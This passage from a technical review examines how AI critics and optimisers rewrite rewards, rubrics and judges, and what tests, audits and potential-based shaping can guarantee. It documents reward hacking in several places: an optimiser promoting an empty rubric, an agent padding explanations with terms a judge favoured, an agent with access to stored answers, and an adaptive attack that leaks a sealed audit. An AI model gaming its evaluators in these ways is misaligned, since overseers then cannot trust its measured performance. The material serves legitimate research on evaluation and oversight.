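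The DeepSWE result is weaker evidence for changing judges. The system replaced its code reviewer three times before it produced the winning coder. All the reviewers it had used by then accepted nearly every proposed code change, whether or not the change passed the tests. Only the last reviewer, introduced after the winning coder, distinguished usefully between them, accepting 35.0 per cent of passing changes and 20.8 per cent of failing ones. The reviewers' verdicts can therefore hardly explain the winning coder's success. Iacob and colleagues report that 83 per cent of accepted code edits affected parts shared by the coder and the reviewer, so work on reviewing may have improved the coder directly.

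Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that judges can drift if the anchor is weak or biased, and that a good anchor limits them to distinctions already present in its labels. In a post about an earlier version, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues described the findings as early results from short searches.

### Controlling the tasks or controlling the reward

A loop that generates its own training tasks can go wrong before anything scores an answer. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short Python programs and predict their output. They separately varied the *gate*, which controlled which programs entered training, and the reward, which scored the predictions. The strict gate admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. A grounded reward compared each prediction with the program's actual output, while an intrinsic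 reward measured how many of 16 predictions agreed. If 12 of them matched, each of those 12 earned 12/16 = 0.75, whether right or wrong.

The intrinsic reward is an extreme case of a judge that changes with the policy, because the policy's current answers set the standard. Pu and colleagues also repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always produce a single integer. The ranges cover different rewards for inventing programs:

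| Gate | Reward for predictions | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Strict | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Strict | Intrinsic | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| None | Grounded | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| None | Intrinsic | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

Without the gate, the intrinsic reward taught the model to give the same answer every time. In Python, agreement was almost perfect after about 200 steps and accuracy was close to zero. The grounded reward also failed in Python, but because the model filled its training data with programs whose output depended on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python stores a set. The recorded output was therefore no longer a reliable standard.

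Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. The evidence for this is strong in Python, but their broader claim that no reward is sufficient without a gate doesn't hold in the artificial language, where the grounded reward prevented collapse. The strict gate also relies on running the programs, so the stable runs with an intrinsic reward had an outside check on their tasks but not on their answers.

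When the gate let in 5 per cent of invalid programs, test accuracy fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between reward and accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 0.651 when the gate let in 20 per cent, but it was 0.004 at 40 per cent. A broader set of tests would have hidden this collapse, because average accuracy on them at 40 per cent was 0.329, slightly above its starting value.

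A gate that admits every valid program and 40 per cent of invalid ones has a J of 0.6 on the measure introduced for judges. For a fixed set of tasks, theory predicts that learning continues while J is above zero. This loop tolerated less error than that because the invalid programs it admitted influenced which programs the model wrote next.

Adding accurate information to only one part of the loop could speed up the collapse. When the gate was off and predictions earned the intrinsic reward, the model reached false agreement sooner if its reward for inventing programs used the programs' real outputs. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the model inventing cleaner programs, which made it easier for the predictions to converge.

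### When a changing judge does better than a fixed one

A fixed judge may be good enough for a short training run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge with calibrated probabilities scored 25,600 answers over 100 training steps. Its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy even though the answers were changing, so retraining the judge would have corrected little.

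A new judge is more useful when the old one can no longer rank the policy's outputs. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) explains why with a simple calculation. If a policy moves a small probability p from answer A to answer B, its expected score changes by p times the difference between their scores. When the judge scores both answers the same, that change is zero, so training favors neither. In the experiments, judges that had adapted to the policy's recent answers supervised it better than older versions did.

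A judge can separate answers well and still rank them wrongly. If a share v of the answers passes a criterion, v(1 − v) measures how well the criterion splits the group. This value is highest when half the answers pass, but it stays the same if the judge swaps every pass and fail. *DynamicRubric* therefore also trains the judge on answers with a known ranking. Wang and colleagues report that in another system, rewards generated entirely by the model often failed to produce a reliable judge without human preference data.

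A changing judge is therefore most likely to beat a fixed one when the fixed judge can no longer tell current outputs apart and developers use outside evidence to decide whether its replacement is better. That evidence should include current outputs, which can reveal new tricks, and outputs the policy no longer produces, which can reveal a change like the one from 2c + n to 2c + 5n − 4. Keeping the judge fixed between replacements gives the policy a stable objective, but how often to replace it depends on how accurate the labels are. Slower updates helped when Sarr's judge had no access to true quality, but continuous correction with accurate labels worked best.

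Sarr's slower schedule is the main exception to the need for outside evidence, because it beat the frozen judge without new measurements of true quality. But a best-of-three result from a toy world is weak support for letting a critic retrain its own judge. For the heater, outside evidence would be comfort reports from the household, including some from nights at temperatures the controller no longer chooses.

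## Rewriting the scoring instructions

A language-model judge follows written instructions, so a critic can change the objective by editing a few sentences, without retraining the judge. These edits take little effort, and people can read every version. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how such edits went wrong over several months in a company's production systems.

### Two loops and ten test suites

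In one of Wahi's loops, a judge uses a rubric to rate software repositories from 1 to 5, a program compares the ratings with reference scores, and a second model rewrites the rubric to bring the ratings closer to those scores. The other loop rewrites the instructions of an agent that reviews contracts. Those instructions are part of the policy, not the objective, but the loop again uses the measured score to choose which version to keep.

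The study covers ten suites of test cases, nine from contract and compliance work and one on code quality. Each suite has between 9 and 100 cases, and most have fewer than 20. Each pass rate comes from a single run, although rerunning an unchanged suite typically changed the result by no more than one case. All the agents and judges are from one model family.

Human reviewers labelled the compliance cases. On the two free-form contract suites, a judge decides whether the output satisfies a written statement. For code quality, senior engineers scored 15 repositories, and a model labelled the other 39 after being tuned to within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. Wahi acknowledges that this puts a language model in the position the paper argues against.

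### How an empty rubric won

In an early prototype, the second model replaced the judge's whole rubric with a short placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose with no ratings. The program that collected the ratings treated this as a reading error and silently entered a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the placeholder as the best version.

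A constant score can have a lower average error than a judge that gives useful information. Suppose engineers give four repositories scores of 2, 3, 4 and 3, and a judge gives them 4, 4, 5 and 4. The judge correctly identifies the best repository, but its average error is 1.25. Answering 3 every time has an average error of only 0.5, although it doesn't distinguish between the repositories at all. A person found this problem in the loop, but comparing each new rubric with the best constant answer would have shown that the empty rubric had no advantage.

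### A wrong label and a favoured vocabulary

In the contract loop, a program converted reviewers' notes into labels by searching for a particular string. If the string was missing, the program recorded "no violation", even when the reviewer's comment described one. A contract that lacked mandatory tax clauses therefore entered the suite as compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which improved agreement with the labels.

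The judge made no error here, and a human judge who applied the same label would have caused the same deletion. Most of the compliance suites have 16 to 19 cases, so one wrong label can move the pass rate by five or six percentage points.

The compliance suites also score the agent's explanations, which pass if a judge rates them equivalent to the human reviewer's. The judge gave extra weight to certain terms, and the optimiser exploited this by making the agent wrap every explanation in a stock passage full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

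The original rate may have been too low, because the judge had failed at least one sound explanation for lacking a standard phrase. The sample was also small. The suite had at most 19 cases, so 23.1 per cent must be 3 out of 13. Since 80 per cent of 13 isn't a whole number, the number of scored explanations probably changed too.

### Six rounds of editing the rubric

Wahi also tried to correct a lenient judge. It had given 4 out of 5 to a library that contained passwords and discarded every error message, and had praised the error handling as defensive. The table converts Wahi's percentages into numbers of repositories:

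| Round | Edit | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Written verification steps | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for a similar leak in user interfaces | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

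The four edits to the rubric's content did not improve exact agreement. The last edit left the rubric unchanged and reversed the order of the judge's output. A language model writes from beginning to end, so a score that comes first can't depend on the reasons that follow it. Wahi concludes that a judge may ignore a rubric, which is only advice, but is constrained by the order of its output.

The percentages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The gain from round five to round six is five repositories. If those five were the only ones to change, chance would produce such a one-sided result about one time in 16. If nine repositories improved and four got worse, the probability would be about one in four. The gain over the original rubric is only three repositories.

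Five repositories is more than Wahi usually saw when rerunning a suite, so the new order probably changed this judge's scores on this set. It is less certain whether it would help on other repositories. The 54 items are enough to rule out a very large benefit from the content edits, since a rise to 70 per cent would have meant 38 matches, but too few to tell whether an edit helps by three points or hurts by three.

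The final judge agreed with the labels on 12 of the 15 repositories in its tuning set (80 per cent). If those 15 are the ones the engineers scored, it agreed on only 16 of the other 39 (41 per cent). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, but a model labelled those 39, so the judge may have disagreed with labels that were wrong.

### The acceptance rule and what it caught

Wahi's system now divides the work on the contract agent's instructions. One model diagnoses failures, another drafts an edit, and a third reviews the draft. None of them can apply it. The system keeps an edit *p* to the instructions *S* only if

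M(p) = 1, T(p) = 1 and R(S with p) ≥ R(S)

M stands for a set of mechanical checks, T for the reviewing model's verdict and R for the measured pass rate on the training cases. The mechanical checks run first, and an edit that fails them is rejected even if the reviewing model would approve it. They limit an edit to one new example and normally two changed instructions, reject text that tells the agent to open files or run commands, and require the output format to stay the same. The format check was added after an edit made the agent return a list instead of a single object, which crashed the scoring program even though the answers were correct.

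The reviewing model can only block edits, so if it is too lenient, it can cause an unnecessary evaluation but can't get an edit accepted on its own. Evaluation takes most of the compute. In one run, diagnosing, drafting and reviewing used about 15,000 tokens, while running the test suite used about 45 million.

Over roughly fifty iterations, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversions:

| Event | Count |
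|---|---|
| Reversion after the pass rate fell | 6 |
| Edit told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many examples | 2 |
| Rubric replaced by a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed a case that honest work can't pass | 1 |

The last event showed that agents in some early runs had access to stored answers. Wahi presents all 13 events as bad promotions that the checks prevented, but this overstates what the checks did. The loop had promoted the placeholder, and a person caught it. The two rejections for too many examples occurred because the drafting model's instructions allowed three examples and the check allowed one. The six reversions are better evidence for the checks, because the reviewing model had approved all six edits, including one that cut a suite's pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

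The rule is only as reliable as R, the reviewing model. Deleting the tax rules raised agreement with the labels, so only R could have stopped that edit. The same is true of the stock passage in the explanations. Wahi also keeps some cases out of training, but the same judge scores them, so they offer little protection against a trick that works on that judge.

Held-out cases can show whether an improvement extends beyond the training cases. On Wahi's largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this unlikely to be a coincidence, but the held-out gain amounts to two cases.

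Wahi acknowledges that the reviewing model has the same weaknesses as other judges, and that the drafting model may learn to satisfy the reviewer instead of improving the edit, because it gets up to three attempts and remembers earlier objections. Three of the eleven failure types have no mechanical remedy. In one of them, a judge failed the agent because it flagged an illegal 36-month contract term but not a stray semicolon. The study doesn't compare the loop with and without the rule, so the rule's overall benefit is unknown.

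### Criteria that an outside check confirms

Another approach is to check each criterion as the critic proposes it. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write short biographies and a critic to name a claim in each that is probably false. An external validator confirms that the claim appears in the biography and checks it against Wikipedia. The critic earns 1 and the writer 0 if the claim is false, and the reverse if it is true.

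A biography is fully correct only if every claim passes, but checking them all takes a lot of work, so the critic looks for one that will fail. With an accurate validator, a correct biography never loses its point, so there are no false negatives. J, the advantage of being correct, is then the share of faulty biographies that the critic catches. A weak critic gives a weaker signal, but it can't penalise a correct biography by inventing a bad criterion.

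With an 8-billion-parameter writer and eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 0.653 to 0.889. Checking every claim during training reached 0.867 but needed 439,000 checks instead of 77,000. Training on a fixed reward model reached 0.723. The final test covered 50 people who had not appeared in training, but it used the same Wikipedia check as training, so it does not test whether the validator is accurate.

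Wu and colleagues also took the design apart, using a 4-billion-parameter writer:

| Training | Correct claims per biography | False claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Critic frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Critic keeps training | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

Random verdicts eliminated the whole gain, so the critic's proposals didn't help without reliable checking. A critic that judged its own proposals would probably do better than random verdicts, because its opinions would carry some information, but the experiment didn't test this.

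The share of correct claims was slightly higher with the frozen critic than with the trained one, partly because the writer made fewer claims with the frozen critic, including fewer correct ones. The validator could confirm that a claim was false, but it could not flag a biography for leaving too much out.

Criteria that check only whether information is present can reward longer answers that aren't better. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* describes an experiment in which such criteria carried 90.2 per cent of the rubric's weight. Training made answers longer and denser with claims. A judge using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. Checking each criterion more accurately doesn't supply criteria that the rubric lacks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement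 Learning* (2026) reports that stronger verifiers substantially reduced exploitation but didn't end it, and that factual correctness still declined.

RLAC's validator for programming is less independent than Wikipedia. The critic proposes a test input, and a reference solution determines the correct output. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote the reference solutions and was also the starting point for the policy, so the solutions and the policy could share mistakes. The researchers kept only the solutions that passed the dataset's existing tests, which GPT-4o had written.

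The reference solution can also determine what an ambiguous task means. One task asked for a function that resizes a drawing and fills "the new area" with empty pixels. The trained critic proposed testing whether the old drawing survived. If the reference solution had erased the drawing, the validator would have treated erasing it as correct.

The model solved 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems before training, 151 after training with the frozen critic, and 153 after training with the trained critic. The average over several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for ordinary training on the existing tests. When GPT-4o wrote the reference solutions, the average was almost the same, at 56.5, so the shared origin probably made little difference.

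### Criteria that favour the newest answer

Wikipedia can't determine whether a reply comforts an anxious person. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, therefore do without an external validator. A single Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters writes both the answers and a separate rubric for each question, and a small frozen judge uses the rubric to score the answers from 0 to 1. The model trains for 50 steps as a policy, then for 50 steps as a rubric writer, and so on. A rubric earns

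0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the worse answer) + 0.3 × (1 if its format is valid, otherwise 0)

In the main experiment, the policy's current answer counts as better than one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. No person labels the answers, so the ranking relies on the assumption that the policy improves with training.

Suppose the newer answer really is better in a share *p* of the pairs. A rubric that detects quality perfectly and separates the answers by a margin *m* earns on average, before the weighting,

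p·m − (1 − p)·m = (2p − 1)m

When *p* is 0.7, that is 0.4*m*. A rubric that detects a recent habit of the policy, such as ending with a summary, earns *m* on every pair. The policy then trains on this rubric, which strengthens the habit. The same rule would rank the last heat-pump controller in the toy example highest, although it had the highest true cost. Some things do constrain training, including the model's prior knowledge and a penalty for moving too far from its original way of writing rubrics.

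Li and colleagues tested the policies on twelve benchmarks, most of which have known answers and so provide an outside check. The average score was 69.3 with trained rubrics, 67.5 with rubrics from the untrained model and 66.7 with rubrics from GPT-4.1. A reward model produced the weakest policy, at 59.7, even though it ranked a fixed set of answers far better than the rubrics did.

The whole advantage of trained rubrics over untrained ones comes from the two programming benchmarks, where scores rose by 12.5 and 10.1 points. The average of the other ten fell by about 0.2. The score on AlpacaEval, the only benchmark of open-ended writing, fell from 45.9 to 42.2. With another base model, OLMo-3-7B, the overall averages were 64.0 with trained rubrics and 63.9 without. These results are good evidence that newest-is-best rankings didn't ruin the policy, but not that they improved its open-ended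 answers.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better rubrics. In one variation without a reward for valid formatting, only 23 per cent of rubrics still had the required format at the end of training, yet the policy averaged 69.5. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, another version of the work that rewards rubrics only for ranking a pair correctly, reports 70.0 with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge, compared with 67.9 for a judge of the same size in *EvoLM*. Differences of two points may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

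The trained rubrics became more specific. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the model wrote a criterion that required the answer 144 and gave it 80 per cent of the weight. The prompt had encouraged this. A small judge can easily check for a number, much as Zhou's judge compared a policy's answer with its own. But the same model writes both the rubric and the answer, so a mistake could appear in both and earn full marks.

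Li and colleagues compared the rubrics with ones that experts had written for health and research questions. The trained rubrics ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the experts' rubrics 58.4 per cent of the time on health questions and 59.3 per cent on research questions. The figures for untrained rubrics were 53.0 and 57.2 per cent, and guessing would give about 50. GPT-4.1 applied the experts' rubrics, so the reference ranking also depends partly on a model's judgement.

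### Who supplies the correct answer

| Design | Source of the correct answer or ranking | Before or comparison | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wahi, judge's rubric | Engineers for 15 repositories, a model for 39 | 46.3% exact agreement | 51.9% |
| RLAC, biographies | Wikipedia | 0.653 of claims correct | 0.889 |
| RLAC, programs | Model-written solutions that passed existing tests | 55.1 average | 56.6 |
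| EvoLM | Assumption that newer answers are better | 67.5 with untrained rubrics | 69.3 |

The largest gain comes from the design with the most independent source, but biographies also had the most obvious errors to remove, so the table doesn't establish that independence caused the gain. RLAC's random-verdict experiment is more direct evidence, because it changed only the source of the verdicts and the gain disappeared. Li and colleagues report no comparable test that shuffled which answer counted as better, so it is unknown how much of EvoLM's result depends on its ranking.

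## Testing and limiting the critic's edits

The acceptance rule in Wahi's field study relied on a test suite that always finished and returned a pass rate. Better labels would have helped, but some limits apply to every automatic test, however carefully built. Designers can also rely less on the test by restricting the edits a critic may make.

### What a test can guarantee

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) treats an automatic test as a program that takes a system and a proposed replacement, and must always stop with a verdict. The system can be a reward function together with the program that trains on it, so an edit to the objective is one kind of replacement. A test is *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts every improvement. Either property is easy to get alone, because a test that rejects everything is sound and one that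 accepts everything is complete.

No test has both properties for unrestricted programs. Suppose a program's true score is 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. For any test that always stops, someone could write a replacement program that runs the test on its own code, then outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it. (Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code.) If the test accepts the replacement, the replacement scores 0, so the test isn't sound. If the test rejects it, the replacement scores 1, so the test isn't complete.

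Randomness doesn't remove the problem. If a randomized test gave the right verdict at least two thirds of the time on every pair, an ordinary program could go through all the possible coin tosses, add up the probability that the test accepts, and accept when that probability was at least a half. That program would be both sound and complete, which is impossible. Hiding the test's code makes the troublesome replacement harder to write, but the replacement still exists, and every verdict gives the proposer some information about the test.

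A test can stay sound by accepting a replacement only if it comes with a proof of improvement that a program can check. The Gödel machine, a self-rewriting system that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is based on this idea. Moser and colleagues show that such a test must miss infinitely many real improvements.

The test can be sound and complete again if it runs each candidate for at most T steps, considers only a fixed number of candidates, and counts anything unfinished as a failure. A candidate that tries to run the test on itself then fails, because the test takes longer than T steps. But the test is sound and complete only for the score measured within T steps, which may differ from the true score.

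### A rising score and a falling one

A simple construction by Moser and colleagues shows how far apart the two scores can move. Suppose a system has six tasks, and a test counts how many it solves within a time limit. The true score also counts tasks solved after the limit. The first version solves all six tasks, but too slowly for the test. Each edit then makes one slow task fast and breaks another:

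| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A test that is sound and complete for the measured score accepts all three edits. No program here exploits the test or depends on its result.

The measured score also becomes more accurate as the system gets worse. If an engineer removed the time limit at the end, she would find that version 3 solves three tasks, as measured. She would discover the loss only by also rerunning version 0 without the limit. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally re-evaluating with a larger time budget, and the example shows why this should include old versions. But a longer test helps only if it measures what the edits damage, and the heat pump's critic never measured wear.

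Rejecting bad edits late may not be enough either, because correcting a flawed test doesn't necessarily undo the edits it let through. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which contaminated test tasks led a model to add a permanent instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

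These results describe the worst case. The impossibility proof does not rule out self-improvement, or useful tests for restricted kinds of program, such as a one-number heater controller, which can't run its own test. The six-task construction proves that a harmful sequence of edits exists, but not how often a real critic would produce one. The theorem doesn't cover tests that ask a person, and how reliable that person is remains an open question.

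### How a hidden audit wears out

An audit of true quality avoids the gap between the two scores, but it usually rests on a limited number of trials. Suppose it runs a policy on 200 independent trials, each scored between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the average of n such trials differs from the true average by more than ε:

P(error > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

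Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the error bound at 95 per cent confidence:

ε = √(log(2/0.05) / 2n)

For 200 trials, this is √(3.69/400) = 0.096.

If the critic submits N candidates, the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than ε is at most N times as large, so the 2 in the formula becomes 2N. For 100 candidates, the error bound rises to √(8.29/400) = 0.144. Testing a hundred candidates on the same trials thus raises the error bound only moderately, provided the results don't influence which candidates the critic submits.

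A critic that learns each verdict before making its next edit has many more possible candidates. Its first candidate is the same whatever the audit contains. Its second depends on whether the audit accepted the first, so there are two possibilities. There are four possibilities for the third, and 2⁹⁹ for the hundredth. In total, the critic might submit any of 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 candidates, and the bound has to cover all of them because nobody can tell in advance which ones will come up:

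| How the critic chooses | Candidates to cover | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | 1 | 0.096 |
| 100 candidates, chosen in advance | 100 | 0.144 |
| Up to 100 candidates, but the audit closes after five acceptances | About 79 million | 0.234 |
| 100 candidates, each chosen after the earlier verdicts | 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 | 0.427 |

The value in the third row is lower than in the last because a long series of rejections has few possible patterns, so limiting the number of acceptances preserves more of the audit than one might expect.

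These are upper bounds, and the actual errors may be much smaller. For one candidate with pass-or-fail trials, the usual 95 per cent margin is at most 0.07. With a bound of 0.427, the audit can no longer guarantee much, though its estimates may still be good.

The audit's estimates can also be inaccurate, even if the critic never sees any trials. Suppose the audit consists of 200 yes-or-no questions and the policy only guesses, so it gets 100 right. Each edit happens to reverse the policy's answer to a different question, and the audit accepts the edit if the score rises. After 100 edits, the audit has on average accepted 50 that corrected a wrong answer and rejected 50 that changed a right answer to a wrong one. The policy now scores 0.75, but it would still get only half of any new questions right. The error of 0.25 is well above the bound for candidates chosen in advance.

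Using new questions for every edit would prevent this, but trials of true quality are often expensive. Keeping the same trials and adding more also works. About 4,000 trials, twenty times as many as for a single candidate, would bring the bound for 100 successive edits back down to 0.096.

### Rewarding progress on a sealed audit

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, ask when a system can safely be rewarded for measured improvement. Their starting point is an old idea about artificial curiosity, which is to reward an agent when its model gets better at predicting or compressing what it observes. They replace the agent's own observations with a fixed audit. If L₀ is the model's initial prediction error on the audit and Lₜ is its error after round t, the reward for that round is Lₜ₋₁ − Lₜ. Over three rounds, the total is

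(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + (L₂ − L₃) = L₀ − L₃

All the intermediate terms cancel, however many rounds there are. The agent can't accumulate reward by getting worse and then better again, because each loss counts against the later gain.

A finite audit only estimates these errors. If its estimate is within Δ of the truth for every model the agent could reach, the first and last estimates can each be wrong by at most Δ, so the total reward exceeds the true improvement by at most 2Δ, however many rounds there are. This guarantee also requires that the agent cannot alter the audit and that training never uses the audit's data. If the agent can reach a huge number of models, as in the example with 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 candidates, Δ may be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

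Mittal and Gupta broke these assumptions one at a time in experiments with small grid puzzles. When the agent was rewarded for gains but not penalized for losses, it collected 1.42 points while its audit result got slightly worse, by 0.07. When the score came from data the agent had selected, the score showed about 40 times as much progress as the audit. When the agent trained directly on an audit of only 24 cases, its measured error fell by 2.39, but its error on new cases rose by 1.50.

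They also attacked an audit of 200 cases by requesting 8,000 scores and using each score to choose the next model. Measured progress exceeded true progress by 3.24, nearly twice the 1.64 they had calculated for the threshold 2Δ. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the 1.64 figure assumes that all 8,000 models were chosen in advance.

Four ways of releasing less information kept the attack below the threshold. Scoring each model on a fresh random part of the audit reduced the gap to 1.37, which is still large. The gap fell to zero when the audit rounded its scores, gave only one score, or used a "ladder", which reports a new score only if it clearly beats the best so far. These measures can also hide small real improvements from an honest critic.

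As a training signal, progress on the audit was only slightly better than no guidance. Agents that used it to choose their practice tasks reached an accuracy of 0.387, compared with 0.376 for agents that practised all tasks equally and 0.391 for agents that skipped the unlearnable ones. Its main benefit was to reduce the time spent on unlearnable random data, which took up 22 per cent of the time of an agent rewarded for progress and half the time of an agent rewarded for encountering prediction errors.

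Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't show that the audit covers everything its users care about. If a sealed audit had measured the heat pump's error variance V perfectly, the critic would have received 1.29 in credit for its five edits, all of it for real improvement on the audit, even though the true cost rose by almost half.

### Edits that cannot change the best policy

Designers can avoid testing some edits by allowing only changes whose effect they can prove in advance. The best-known example is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999 to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best.

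Suppose a robot hand has to open a door and receives a reward only when it succeeds. A critic might add a bonus for approaching the handle. If the hand could move away at no cost and approach again, it could earn the bonus forever without opening the door. In the shaping method, the critic instead assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher near the handle. Whenever the system moves from state s to state s′, the reward changes by

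γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over T steps, starting from s₀, the discounted sum of these changes is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every later potential cancels in the same way, except the last, so the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the first term vanishes over infinitely many steps if γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded. The other term depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't choose. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

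With a discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of 10 near the handle and 0 elsewhere, approaching the handle earns 9. Moving away one step later loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9, so the loop earns nothing overall. Hovering near the handle also earns nothing overall, because the hand earns 9 on arrival and then loses 1 at every step, and those losses add up to 9 after discounting.

This limit on edits is easy to enforce if the critic can write only the function Φ and a fixed program calculates the change in reward from Φ. Even if the critic is completely wrong about where the handle is, the best policy will still be to open the door.

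The same proof shows why shaping can't correct a wrong goal. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, adding the same amount to every policy's value preserves the order of all policies, not only the best one. If the objective ranks a cold bedroom above a warm one and the household prefers the warm one, no choice of Φ will reverse the ranking.

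According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), potential shaping is the only kind of edit based on the states and action in each step that is certain to preserve the best policies in every environment, apart from rescaling the whole reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, ignoring rewards for steps that can never occur, any edit that changes the return of every possible run by the same constant must be potential shaping.

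Designers therefore have to choose whether to let a critic do more than shape the reward. Limiting the heat pump's critic to shaping would have blocked all five reductions of the effort penalty, both helpful and harmful, because each one changed the best gain.

The proof also depends on details that a program can get wrong. If training stops after a fixed time, the final potential may not shrink to zero. At the end of Demirel and colleagues' simulated day, it would still have about 6 per cent of its full weight, so a potential that favours warm rooms would give the controller a small reward for ending the day with warm rooms. Setting the potential to zero at the end removes this effect.

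A critic that changes Φ during a run can cause a similar problem. If the old and new potentials of the current state differ, they don't cancel, and the policy can gain reward by being in the right state when the change occurs. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that potentials may vary with time if each step uses the potential for the correct moment. It also describes a 2015 method that converts any reward into a time-varying potential. Researchers showed in 2022 that this method could change the best policy, so a critic's claim that its edit is potential-based is worth checking.

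Even correct shaping can lower true quality when the objective is flawed, because it can help training maximize that objective. In the earlier example with warm days and cool nights, the household was best off when training stopped early, at the side of the square. Shaping prevents the critic from changing how the objective ranks policies, so the corner would still rank best, and the heater might reach it sooner, to the household's detriment.

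### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Correcting a wrong goal requires information about the right one. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), that information comes from comparisons between pairs of runs. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, keeps the reward function that a person wrote and adds a learned correction g. Each round has four steps:

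1. Train a policy on the written reward plus the current correction.
2. Record runs from this policy and from a *reference policy*, such as an older controller or a simple rule.
3. Ask which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit a new correction to all the answers so far.

A person's preferences between runs don't fully determine how to correct the written reward. Suppose the reward gives one run 5 points and another 3, but the person prefers the second. The correction could raise the second run's reward or lower the first's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect most reward hacking to come from rewards that are too generous, so they favor lowering the first run's reward.

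The training loss has three terms. The main term makes the corrected reward agree with the person's answers, assuming that the probability of preferring a run with corrected return A to one with corrected return B is 1/(1 + exp(B − A)). The second penalises corrections to runs in pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly. The third applies to pairs that the written reward ranked wrongly, and penalises corrections to the preferred run only, which favours lowering the other run's reward. The last two terms lose influence as more comparisons arrive, so the method can still raise a reward if the evidence supports it.

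When the heat pump's critic removed the effort penalty, it made the objective more generous than the true cost for every controller that used any effort. This is the kind of mistake this design is meant to handle. A correction would only have to restore a penalty, but learning that penalty would again take comparisons from somebody who knew about the wear.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with known flaws in their rewards:

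| Task | Flaw in the written reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts treatment costs ahead of health | 1,521 |
| Merging self-driving cars into traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the slip road | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | A sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered | 361 |

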